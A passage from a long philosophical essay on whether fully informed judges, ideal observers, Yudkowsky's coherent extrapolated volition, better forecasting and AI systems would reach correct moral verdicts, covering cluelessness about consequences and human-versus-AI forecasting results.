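Britain faced this problem when it regulated embryo research. In 1984 a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock asked how people should treat embryos, but declined to decide when a person begins. It recommended allowing research up to 14 days after fertilisation, around when an embryo can no longer split into twins. Some members dissented, but Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. The law allows licensed researchers to destroy a ten-day-old embryo and leaves open whether that embryo is a person.

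## Would a fully informed judge reach the correct moral verdict?

The British committee on embryo research had to recommend a law without deciding whether an embryo is a person. A fully informed judge would know every fact about embryos and souls and could foresee the effects of every possible law. Many philosophers have thought that she would reach the correct moral verdict if she were also impartial and consistent. They call such a judge an *ideal observer*. *Full-information accounts* are a wider family of theories, which hold that what is good or right depends on what someone would want or approve of if they knew all the relevant facts.

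If knowledge alone is enough to reach the right moral verdict, anyone who reaches a wrong one must be missing a fact or failing to take one in. A fully informed judge could still be wrong if she also needs impartiality, imagination or ordinary human feeling.

### Four versions of the idea

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. He chose the observer's traits by looking at how people criticise one another's moral judgments, for example by pointing out that someone is ignorant or biased. His observer has six traits:

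- It knows every nonmoral fact. (If it had to know the moral facts too, the definition would be circular.)
- It can picture all these facts at once, as vividly as if it were seeing them.
- It is *disinterested*, so it doesn't favour any particular person or group, including itself.
- It is *dispassionate*, so it feels no jealousy, self-love or personal hatred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reads Firth more strictly, as ruling out all emotion.
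- It is consistent.
- In other respects it is normal.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without praise, blame or reward from anyone else. For example, a man who went hungry as a child might hoard money he will never need. If the urge fades once he has pictured his savings and his modest bills often enough, it fails the test. According to WordDisk's *Richard Brandt*, he offered this as a "reforming definition", a proposal for how to use the word "rational" in future. He applied the test to morality by asking which moral code people would support for their own society if their desires had passed it.

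Peter Railton's 1986 version relies on an adviser. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. Railton asked what the adviser would want *for the person advised*, because the two may need different things. A fully informed adviser has no use for a map, but he would want a lost traveller to have one. When Railton turned from a person's own good to morality, he added that the interests of everyone affected count equally.

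In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a coherent set of desires. He also claimed that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there are no moral facts.

### A definition or a guide?

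An ideal observer's approval might be what *makes* an act right, or acts might be right or wrong for some other reason and the observer merely very good at telling which. A moral realist can accept the second view but usually not the first, which Kawall (2006) defends in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*.

In 2005, David Enoch raised a puzzle about the first use, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay about these theories. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if a judge's approval makes acts right, why should it matter whether the judge is well informed?

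Lonnie's case suggests a good reason to give an idealised judge the facts. He wants to feel better but is wrong about what would achieve it, so he has made a mistake by his own standards, which more information would correct. This isn't a reason to make the judge impartial as well, because a selfish man who takes more than his share may have made no mistake about how to get what he wants.

A more practical complaint is that nobody can know what such a judge would think. The English philosopher R. M. Hare described an "archangel" with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses", and it seems unlikely that we could guess the opinions of such a being. Feminist philosophers such as Marilyn Friedman add that people are poor at noticing their own biases, and would do better to talk to others than to imagine a god's point of view.

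Kawall replies that a definition of rightness doesn't also have to be a method for making decisions. We can predict how a bat will react without having its sonar, and if conversation is the best way to expose a bias, then someone who accepts Firth's theory should have more conversations. He also thinks we can learn from admirable people. Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression, knew a lot about poverty and never took the motion of distant comets into account, which gives us some reason to think that an ideal observer wouldn't either.

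This is convincing about comets, but exemplars can help us predict an ideal observer's moral verdicts only if we have chosen the right ones. Kawall picks Day as a model because he already approves of what she did, and a Virginian in 1850 might have picked a kindly slaveholder.

### Two ideal observers might disagree

Brandt replied to Firth in 1955 that two ideal observers could react differently to the same act. The traits Firth requires of an ideal observer leave room for differences in temperament and upbringing. A Hopi adult and a white American might each acquire all the traits and still feel differently about children who play roughly with a bird.

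Impartial observers could still disagree. Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug, which would give Ruth, who is 70, another twelve years of life, or Sam, who is 20, another nine. One observer wants patients to gain as many years as possible and chooses Ruth. Another gives priority to whoever has lived least and chooses Sam. They know the same facts, and neither is biased, since each would apply the same rule if Ruth and Sam changed places.

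On Firth's definition, giving the drug to Ruth is right only if every ideal observer would approve, and wrong only if every one would disapprove. If they disagree, it is neither. That may be acceptable for a few hard cases, but if ideal observers often disagree, many of the acts we consider right or wrong are neither.

In a 1984 book, Thomas Carson accepted that ideal observers might disagree and made moral truth relative. On this kind of view, an act is right relative to a person if an ideal observer of the appropriate kind for that person would approve of it. But this gives up one of the theory's attractions. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth can explain how people really contradict each other about morality. If I say that every ideal observer would approve of giving Ruth the drug and you deny it, we can't both be right. On the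 relative view we could both be right, because each of us could be talking about a different observer.

Smith's theory faces the same difficulty. He pointed out that people often come to agree through moral argument, which is some reason to hope that fully rational people would too. But it seems that someone could know all the facts, have coherent desires, and still give either answer about Ruth and Sam. David Sobel argued in 1999 that we have no good reason to expect the desires of rational people to converge.

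### Can one mind compare every life?

A judge who has to choose between two policies needs to know how good or bad people's lives would be under each. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued against the idea that anyone could know this well enough, and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable even as an account of what is good for one person.

The judge won't learn what a life is like to live by reading a description of it, so the judge would have to live each life. Sobel considered two ways of doing this.

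In the *serial* version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all, and these memories change how she experiences each later life. By her hundredth life, she can no longer find out what it is like to fall in love for the first time, or to live contentedly in one village without knowing of any other way to live. She needed to know what such a life is like for someone without those memories, but she learns only what it is like for someone who has lived ninety-nine others.

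In the *amnesia* version, she forgets each life before she starts the next, so she experiences each one fresh, and all her memories return at the end. But as a monk she thought ambition was foolish, and as a politician she thought prayer was a waste of time. She then has to decide which of these opinions to trust, and she can't work out how from her memories alone.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains that the adviser in such theories must understand a person's possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati doubted that anyone could do this for every life, because what a person can appreciate depends on what she is like. For example, a timid woman and a bold one appreciate different things about climbing a cliff, and no one can be both at once.

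Sobel's critics mostly reply that he asks too much of the judge. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument and finds that it requires a judge who never makes a mistake. The essay objects that no moral theory could meet that standard, since anyone who applies one will sometimes face a question she can't answer. It also describes several earlier replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it.

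A commenter on the essay compares Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his being beaten by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. The example limits the reach of Sobel's argument but doesn't refute it, because easy comparisons don't show that the hard ones have answers. A definition of "bald" can be usable even though it leaves some heads unclassified. Similarly, a judge who can't rank the monk's life against the politician's could still condemn someone who had the baboons attack Bob.

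### Which way of presenting the facts?

Brandt wanted people to picture the facts in an ideally vivid way. David Velleman objected in 1988 that no single way is ideal. One can convey the same fact in words, pictures or numbers, and each may affect what people want differently. Suppose a new road will kill nine people a year and save commuters ten minutes a day. A judge might see a table of figures, photographs of nine victims, or a film of a father getting home in time to read to his children. All three can be accurate, but she may oppose the road after seeing the photographs and support it after seeing the film.

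The judge could look at everything, but then someone has to decide how many photographs to show her for each minute of film, and in what order. Firth's observer avoids the problem of order by picturing all the facts at once. No human being can do that, so it is hard to say how an otherwise normal person who could would react.

Imagining the facts vividly doesn't always improve a judgment. Allan Gibbard observed that he might lose the desire to dine with friends if he kept vividly in mind what was going on in their digestive systems. He would be responding to real facts, but his reaction wouldn't show that there is anything wrong with wanting to dine with them. Similarly, a judge who can't stop picturing the surgeon's knife might vote against an operation that would save a child.

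### Why listen to someone so different?

Knowledge might change a judge so much that we no longer have reason to care what she wants. Sobel suggested that a fully informed version of a person might see her ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish her ordinary self dead. In Railton's account, the fully informed adviser is supposed to want what is good for the person as she actually is, but an adviser who finds that person's life pitiful may be unable to want this.

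Rosati had another reason for thinking that our informed selves lack authority over us. As Beaulieu (1997) reports it, full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, even though those motives may conflict with their ideals. A greedy man who wishes he weren't greedy could learn every fact and still be greedy. Beaulieu replies that this wish is itself one of his motives, so his idealised self should have it too. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which motive should prevail.

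Rosati's argument relies on the view that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines and rejects five arguments Rosati gives for a view of this kind. If Sarch is right, an adviser's recommendation could be good for someone who can't see its appeal. That makes strange advice less absurd, but it still doesn't give that person a way to tell whether the advice is good.

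### Informed people with strange ends

Hume's point that facts alone don't yield an "ought" suggests a more basic problem. Information can show people how to get what they want, but it may not change what they ultimately want. Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose beliefs and plans are perfectly coherent and whose ultimate aim is to cause as much suffering as possible. Learning more about the nervous system would make him better at torture. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly sore arm on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the operation will hurt.

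In 2009, Sharon Street called such people *ideally coherent eccentrics*. She thinks reasons depend on what a person already values, so she accepts that Caligula would be making no mistake. She adds that anyone with such values would be very unlike a human being, and that the conclusion seems outrageous partly because we picture someone like ourselves. Parfit thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, whatever they value and whatever day it is. Street and Parfit disagree about whether the eccentrics are in error, but on both views information alone wouldn't change the eccentrics' values.

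Real people are rarely so coherent. Someone who is cruel to a servant may also love his children and hate being laughed at, and learning how the servant feels may arouse some of his other feelings. So new information could change a real person's verdict even if it wouldn't change that of an ideally coherent eccentric. Whether the new verdict is better depends on which feelings the person has.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

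In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an idealisation of this sort into a machine. He said that an AI powerful enough for its goal to determine humanity's future should do what humanity would want under better conditions, which he called our *coherent extrapolated volition*.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is easy to work out in this case. He then extends the idea by proposing that an AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together", meaning that they had continued to develop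 in one another's company.

The third step goes well beyond supplying information. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is actually acting from hatred, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the killing out of his volition.

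Yudkowsky named three things to watch for in such predictions. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The AI acts only where people's volitions cohere. This isn't a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic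 to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely and visibly rather than guess.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. It also says that the AI should extrapolate the wishes of currently existing humans. This is already a moral choice, because farm animals and people not yet born would count only to the extent that existing humans would care about them after extrapolation.

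Requiring coherence deals fairly well with eccentrics, because one Caligula wouldn't get his way against everyone else. It is less clear what protects the result if many people have bad ideals. In the example, the AI removes Fred's hatred because Fred wishes he didn't hate. Another man might despise his own pity for Steve and wish he were more ruthless, and the same step would remove his pity. Yudkowsky's proposal gives a humane result only if most people, on reflection, would wish to be kinder than they are. That may be true of human nature, but making the AI more intelligent would not make it true.

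### Who chooses the idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. But he doubts that there is one correct way to idealise anybody. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. The ordinary Carlsmith can't understand the appeal and would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the larger mind tells him would be a terrible mistake. The larger mind might have seen something precious that he can't, or it might have gone wrong as it was enlarged.

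Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. A full-information account seems to require that her idealised self has read it, but it isn't obvious that this makes egoism right for her.

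Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure, one of which is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks. Full information is the most promising candidate. But he points out that if imperfect knowledge can't settle conflicts between people's basic values, perfect knowledge won't either. People may also end up with different values if they learn the same facts in a different order.

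Another option is to use whichever procedure the person now favours. But she may be undecided about that too, or she may trust the wrong procedure. For example, she might choose one that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned anything.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealised version of her would choose, but this is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a successfully brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. Ten copies of her could spend a thousand years checking each step, but the number ten is arbitrary, and the copies would need checking too.

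Different procedures might still produce similar verdicts. Carlsmith doubts that many plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call such lives mistakes without deciding which version is the true one. Where the versions disagree, he would treat them as advisers and choose for himself whom to follow. This seems a sensible way to use an imagined judge, but it means giving up the hope that the judge's verdict is correct by definition. It also leaves the choice of adviser to someone who, by assumption, knows less than any of them.

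### Which traits do the work?

We can test what an ideal observer's traits contribute by giving them one at a time to Caligula, who enjoys other people's suffering. If he knows every fact, he knows exactly what hurts people. If he can imagine their pain vividly, he can enjoy it more. If he is consistent, he makes no exceptions, and if he is disinterested, he wants everyone to suffer equally, including himself. Being dispassionate in the weaker sense doesn't stop him either, because he can want people to suffer without being angry with anyone in particular.

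The stricter reading requires an observer with no emotions at all. Caligula would then lose his pleasure in cruelty, but he might also stop caring about anything. Brandt himself came to doubt that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that nobody has a motive to resolve a moral dilemma unless the outcome matters to them.

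So Firth's list excludes Caligula mainly through its last item, that the observer is otherwise normal. "Normal" could mean having the feelings most people have, but then cruelty might be right if most people enjoyed it. Or it could mean having the feelings people *ought* to have, which is a moral assumption.

Other philosophers make the assumption openly. Campbell (2018) defines moral value by the response of a spectator who is benevolent as well as informed and rational. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that philosophers choose the judge's traits to remove common flaws in human judgment, and often include empathy. But people have to agree that a lack of empathy is a flaw before they will add empathy to the list. Kawall earlier suggested, in *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), starting with the traits healthy humans consider ideal and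 letting judges with those traits refine the list. The word "healthy" raises the same question as "normal".

If we keep adding traits until the observer can't go wrong, the theory becomes empty. The philosopher C. D. Broad objected in 1959 that if we define the observer as always judging properly, we can't also use the observer to explain what proper judgment is. Such an observer is also useless as a guide, since someone who isn't wise doesn't know what a perfectly wise person would choose.

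Impartiality is a moral assumption too, though a more widely shared one. Godwin would want a judge who cares no more for her mother than for a stranger, while Williams would think she lacked something. Brad Hooker's partial solution is that a judge can be impartial about which *rules* to approve and still approve a rule that tells parents to put their own children first. That would satisfy many people, but probably not Williams, because people would still need a rule to permit them to act out of love.

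These theories are still useful even though they rely on moral assumptions. Nearly everyone who wonders what an ideal observer would say already thinks that cruelty is bad and that judges shouldn't take bribes. They can build both convictions into the observer, then ask what they would think if they also had their facts right. But they can't use the observer to prove to Caligula that cruelty is wrong, or to decide between two people who would build it differently. A judge who knew everything about a ten-day-old embryo would still have to decide how much its possible future matters, and Firth's list leaves that to whatever a normal person would feel.

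## How far can the consequences of actions be predicted?

Unlike a fully informed judge, people have to predict what follows from an act, and a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong verdict. Ann's verdict would be wrong, for example, if her speed limit turned out to prevent only one injury a year. Better forecasts would correct such mistakes, but some philosophers think nobody can forecast most of the consequences that matter.

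### Lenman's argument

*Consequentialism and cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) describes an imaginary bandit, Richard, who raids a village in ancient Germany and spares a pregnant woman, Angie. Anybody would say he did the right thing, but Adolf Hitler turns out to be one of Angie's distant descendants.

Lenman used such cases against consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. His argument, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out in numbered steps, runs roughly as follows:

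1. Some acts are *identity-affecting*, meaning that they change which people come to exist. A couple who conceive a few minutes later will almost certainly have a different child.
2. That child will affect who else is born, and so on. The effects probably keep spreading, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad overall.
3. Many important acts, such as killing and saving lives, are identity-affecting. Many trivial ones, such as stopping a stranger to ask the time, help to cause acts that are.
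4. So the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
5. If rightness depends on the total, we have almost no idea which acts are right. A moral theory should be able to guide us, so consequentialism is inadequate.

Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*. Some consequentialists had denied step 2. J. J. C. Smart supposed that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond, and Mason notes that Smart and Shelly Kagan both thought we could focus on near consequences and ignore distant ones. The ripple comparison is a poor one for births, since one extra child can have thousands of descendants. But there may be another reason to ignore distant effects.

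### A small known gain

Suppose act A will do 10 units more good than act B in the near future. Nobody knows how their later effects differ. The difference follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000 units, so it is as likely to favour A as B.

A is better overall unless the later effects favour B by more than 10 units, or a hundredth of a standard deviation. The probability that A is better is therefore only about 50.4%. Lenman is right that someone who chooses A can have hardly any confidence that it will turn out better.

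She still has a reason to choose A, because the later effects average out to zero and A's *expected* total is therefore 10 units higher than B's. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, similarly argues that high but invisible stakes do not change ordinary verdicts about expected value.

Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* replies that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if nobody can tell how a single act will turn out. The example shows how this could work. Over 10,000 independent choices like this one, always choosing A gains 100,000 units on average. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of choices, so it is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units. Always choosing A therefore has about an 84% chance of doing more good than always choosing B.

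### Simple and complex cluelessness

These replies assume that the later effects have a mean of zero. Lenman doubted that we may treat two possibilities as equally likely merely because we have no evidence for either. Hilary Greaves defends this kind of reasoning in *Cluelessness* (2016), at least for what she calls *simple* cluelessness. For every story in which asking a stranger the time leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally good story in which not asking does.

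She is more worried about *complex* cluelessness, where we have some reason to think that one act's later effects will tend to be much better than another's, some reason to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, giving money for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population might use up scarce resources or produce more inventors.

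In a case like this, the mean of the later effects might be −50 instead of 0. If we chose A once, it would turn out better about 48% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. But choosing A 10,000 times would almost certainly do harm, with an expected loss of 400,000 units. Burch-Brown's reply works only if we know which patterns are advantageous.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Pure cases of simple cluelessness are hard to find. For example, helping a man across the road might make him more trusting, and trusting people may tend to do better or worse in life.

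However, complex cluelessness is in one way more tractable than simple cluelessness, because research could improve some of the forecasts involved. Demographers can study whether families have fewer children when fewer children die, for example, whereas nobody can study which sperm would have reached the egg if a stranger had not stopped to look at his watch.

### Does morality depend on the total?

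Another response is to deny that the rightness of an act depends on its distant consequences. Someone might say that Richard acted rightly in sparing Angie because killing her would have been murder, whatever her descendants did. But Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and she thinks the problem is just as bad for non-consequentialist theories.

Unpredictable consequences may be an even greater problem for some non-consequentialists. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that if causing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, we should do as little as possible, because almost any trip to the shops will change who is born and so help to cause some future murder. The natural reply is that people are responsible only for harms they could foresee. This is plausible, but consequentialists can say much the same by judging people's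 decisions by the results they could expect.

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We can't rule out that we are dreaming, but few people conclude that there is no external world. Similarly, our ignorance of the total consequences doesn't show that something other than consequences makes acts right. This reply defends consequentialism as a theory of what matters, but it doesn't help anyone decide about the mosquito nets.

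### What a weak forecast is worth

If later effects are so large, even a poor forecast of them could be valuable. Suppose a forecast of the difference in A's and B's later effects explains 10% of its variance. The correlation *r* between the forecast and the truth is then √0.1, or 0.316. If both follow bell curves, and we ignore the known 10 units, someone who follows the forecast picks the better act with probability

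1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π = 60%.

The table gives the result for other forecasts, along with the average gain over choosing without one.

| Variance explained | Picks the better act | Average gain (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 40 |
| 5% | 57% | 89 |
| 10% | 60% | 126 |
| 20% | 65% | 178 |
| 50% | 75% | 282 |
| 100% | 100% | 399 |

Someone using the 10% forecast would still choose wrongly four times in ten, yet would gain almost a third as much as someone with perfect foresight, because the forecast is right more often when the two acts differ a lot. The gain of 126 units is also far more than the 10 units that were known from the start. Better forecasts could therefore improve verdicts a lot, if anyone can explain even a tenth of the variance in what matters. Nobody can check whether forecasts achieve this for the total consequences of an act, because nobody ever sees them, but forecasters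 do have a record on narrower questions.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from experts on politics and economics to compare with what later happened. He published the results in 2005. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Simple rules, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, beat most of them.

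Tetlock then entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. His team recruited thousands of volunteers and found that a small group, whom he called *superforecasters*, were consistently much more accurate than the rest. Most of the questions concerned events less than a year away. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for events about five years away.

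Some things can be predicted further ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a slow process that leaves traces, but not which borders would change.

Knowing a subject well doesn't always make people better at predicting, even over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were equally accurate overall. The participants also forecast risks up to 2100, but those forecasts can't be scored yet.

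### Predicting a child's life

Many moral decisions concern individual lives, such as whether to take a child into care. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict how individual lives turn out from unusually rich data. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. They gave teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information per family, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction.

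All 160 teams predicted the outcomes poorly. The best models explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. By the formula above, a model that explains 20% correctly identifies which of two children gets better grades about 65% of the time. A simple model with four predictors, such as the mother's education, did nearly as well as the best entries.

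To find out why, Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their findings in 2024. They distinguished two sources of error. The first was that the teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, too few to reveal complicated patterns. A larger sample would reduce that error. But the data also lacked much of what shaped a child's grades, because the survey didn't cover it, measured it too crudely, or ended at age nine, too early to record later events such as a friendship formed at twelve.

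When outcomes for individual children are hard to predict, it is hard to decide what to do for one child, but the average effect of a policy may still be predictable. A randomised trial of free tutoring can show that it raises grades on average even if nobody can predict which pupils will benefit. Conversely, a model can use a mother's education to predict her child's grades without showing how those grades would change if someone paid for her to return to college.

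### AI against the best human forecasters

The best AI systems now predict short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters on a scale where always answering "50%" earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In October 2026, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models just over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Even the best forecasters are much closer to always answering "50%" than to perfect foresight.

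The results vary by type of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) distinguishes questions about regular data series, such as share prices, from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern one-off events. In early results, seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data-series questions. On the market and forecasting-site questions, a system from the company Cassi AI had just overtaken them for the first time.

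Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. On the market questions, Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the current market price, so they can copy it. None of the 527 forecasters on the list in August had demonstrably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. Copying a good price is sensible, but few moral decisions have a market price to copy.

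The forecasting website Metaculus runs a test that avoids some of these problems, because its professional forecasters, who can confer with one another, answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same week. The test compares the probabilities that a team of ten bots and a team of ten professionals gave to the actual outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning that they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the gap at −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a gap of −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

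In the spring tournament, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better on numerical ones. The tournament had 99 questions, only nine of them multiple-choice, so these differences may be due to chance.

These results are weak evidence about longer-term forecasting. The spring questions all had answers by May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones. An AI system could match superforecasters at predicting next month's petrol price and still be no better than Tetlock's experts at predicting events in 2035.

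Choosing an act also requires conditional forecasts. A minister deciding whether to hire more police needs to know how much crime there would be if she did and if she didn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought that AI had improved since, but still fell short of top superforecasters.

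Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Cities often hire police because crime is rising, so "if this city hires more police, crime will be high" may be true even though the police reduce crime. The minister needs a *causal* forecast, which separates the effect of hiring from the reasons for it. Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on.

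### Which errors can better systems reduce?

More data and computing can reduce errors that come from small samples, unread documents and crude analysis. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He says AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Few human forecasters could put that much work into one question.

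Chaotic systems set a harder limit, because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Suppose an error in a forecast doubles every two days. Making the starting measurements ten times more accurate delays a given error by a little over three doublings, or about a week. Gaining another week requires measurements ten times more accurate again. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists think detailed weather forecasts will never reach much beyond two weeks. Which child a couple conceives may be just as sensitive to small disturbances, so simple cluelessness looks permanent. Some long-range forecasts are still possible in chaotic systems. We know that July will be warmer than January in London, although we can't predict the weather on a particular day months ahead.

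Prediction is also difficult because people react to forecasts. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the AI predicts a famine, governments may send food and prevent it. A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions, but not if someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever she announces.

Discoveries also make consequences hard to predict. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict today what we will discover only tomorrow, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean already having made it. Forecasts of AI have had this problem. Alexander recounts that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. One surprise proves little, but he says that these forecasters have underestimated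 AI's progress every year.

Finally, forecasters learn from seeing their mistakes, but on many moral questions they never see them. A policy's effects on people in 2150 will come too late for anyone alive today to learn from them, and nobody can observe the effects of a policy that a government rejected. For example, researchers estimating whether executions deter murder can't observe how many murders there would have been under a different policy. Randomised trials help where governments can run them, but governments can't run them for decisions such as whether to go to war.

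### Verdicts that need little prediction

People can reach many moral verdicts without much foresight. A landlord who knows he owes his tenant her deposit can see that he should return it without forecasting anything. Some verdicts depend on consequences that are immediate and undisputed. Setting fire to a cat is wrong because of what will happen to the cat in the next minute, and we have no reason to expect later benefits that could make up for it.

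In the worked example, better forecasts would seldom overturn a verdict like that. Suppose an act does 1,000 units of certain harm now, instead of 10 units of good. A forecast that explains 10% of the variance in the act's later effects could justify it only by predicting a later benefit of more than 1,000 units. The forecast's predictions have a standard deviation of 316 units, so this would happen less than once in a thousand cases. When the known difference is 10 units, as it may be between two sensible health policies, the same forecast would reverse the verdict nearly half the time.

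## Would an AI that knows more give better moral verdicts?

An AI that had read every trial report and accident record could correct many of the factual mistakes that lead people to wrong verdicts. It could tell Ann and Ben how many injuries a lower speed limit is likely to prevent, or tell a doctor that many people with serious disabilities call their lives good. Whether its own verdicts would be better than ours also depends on what it values.

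### The case for yes

The simplest argument is that AI systems know more than any person can. Scientific American's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?* quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who thinks language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because they have learned from far more books and social experiences than any human could. AI systems also forecast short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters and can help people find the premises they disagree on, as the models in the podcast study did.

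An AI also has no personal stake in most disputes. It doesn't own the landlord's flat or eat pork, and it has no friends who would shun it for changing its mind about guns. Unlike the students in the motorcycle experiment, it could read the case file with nothing to win. (The company that sells the AI may have a stake, especially in disputes about AI.)

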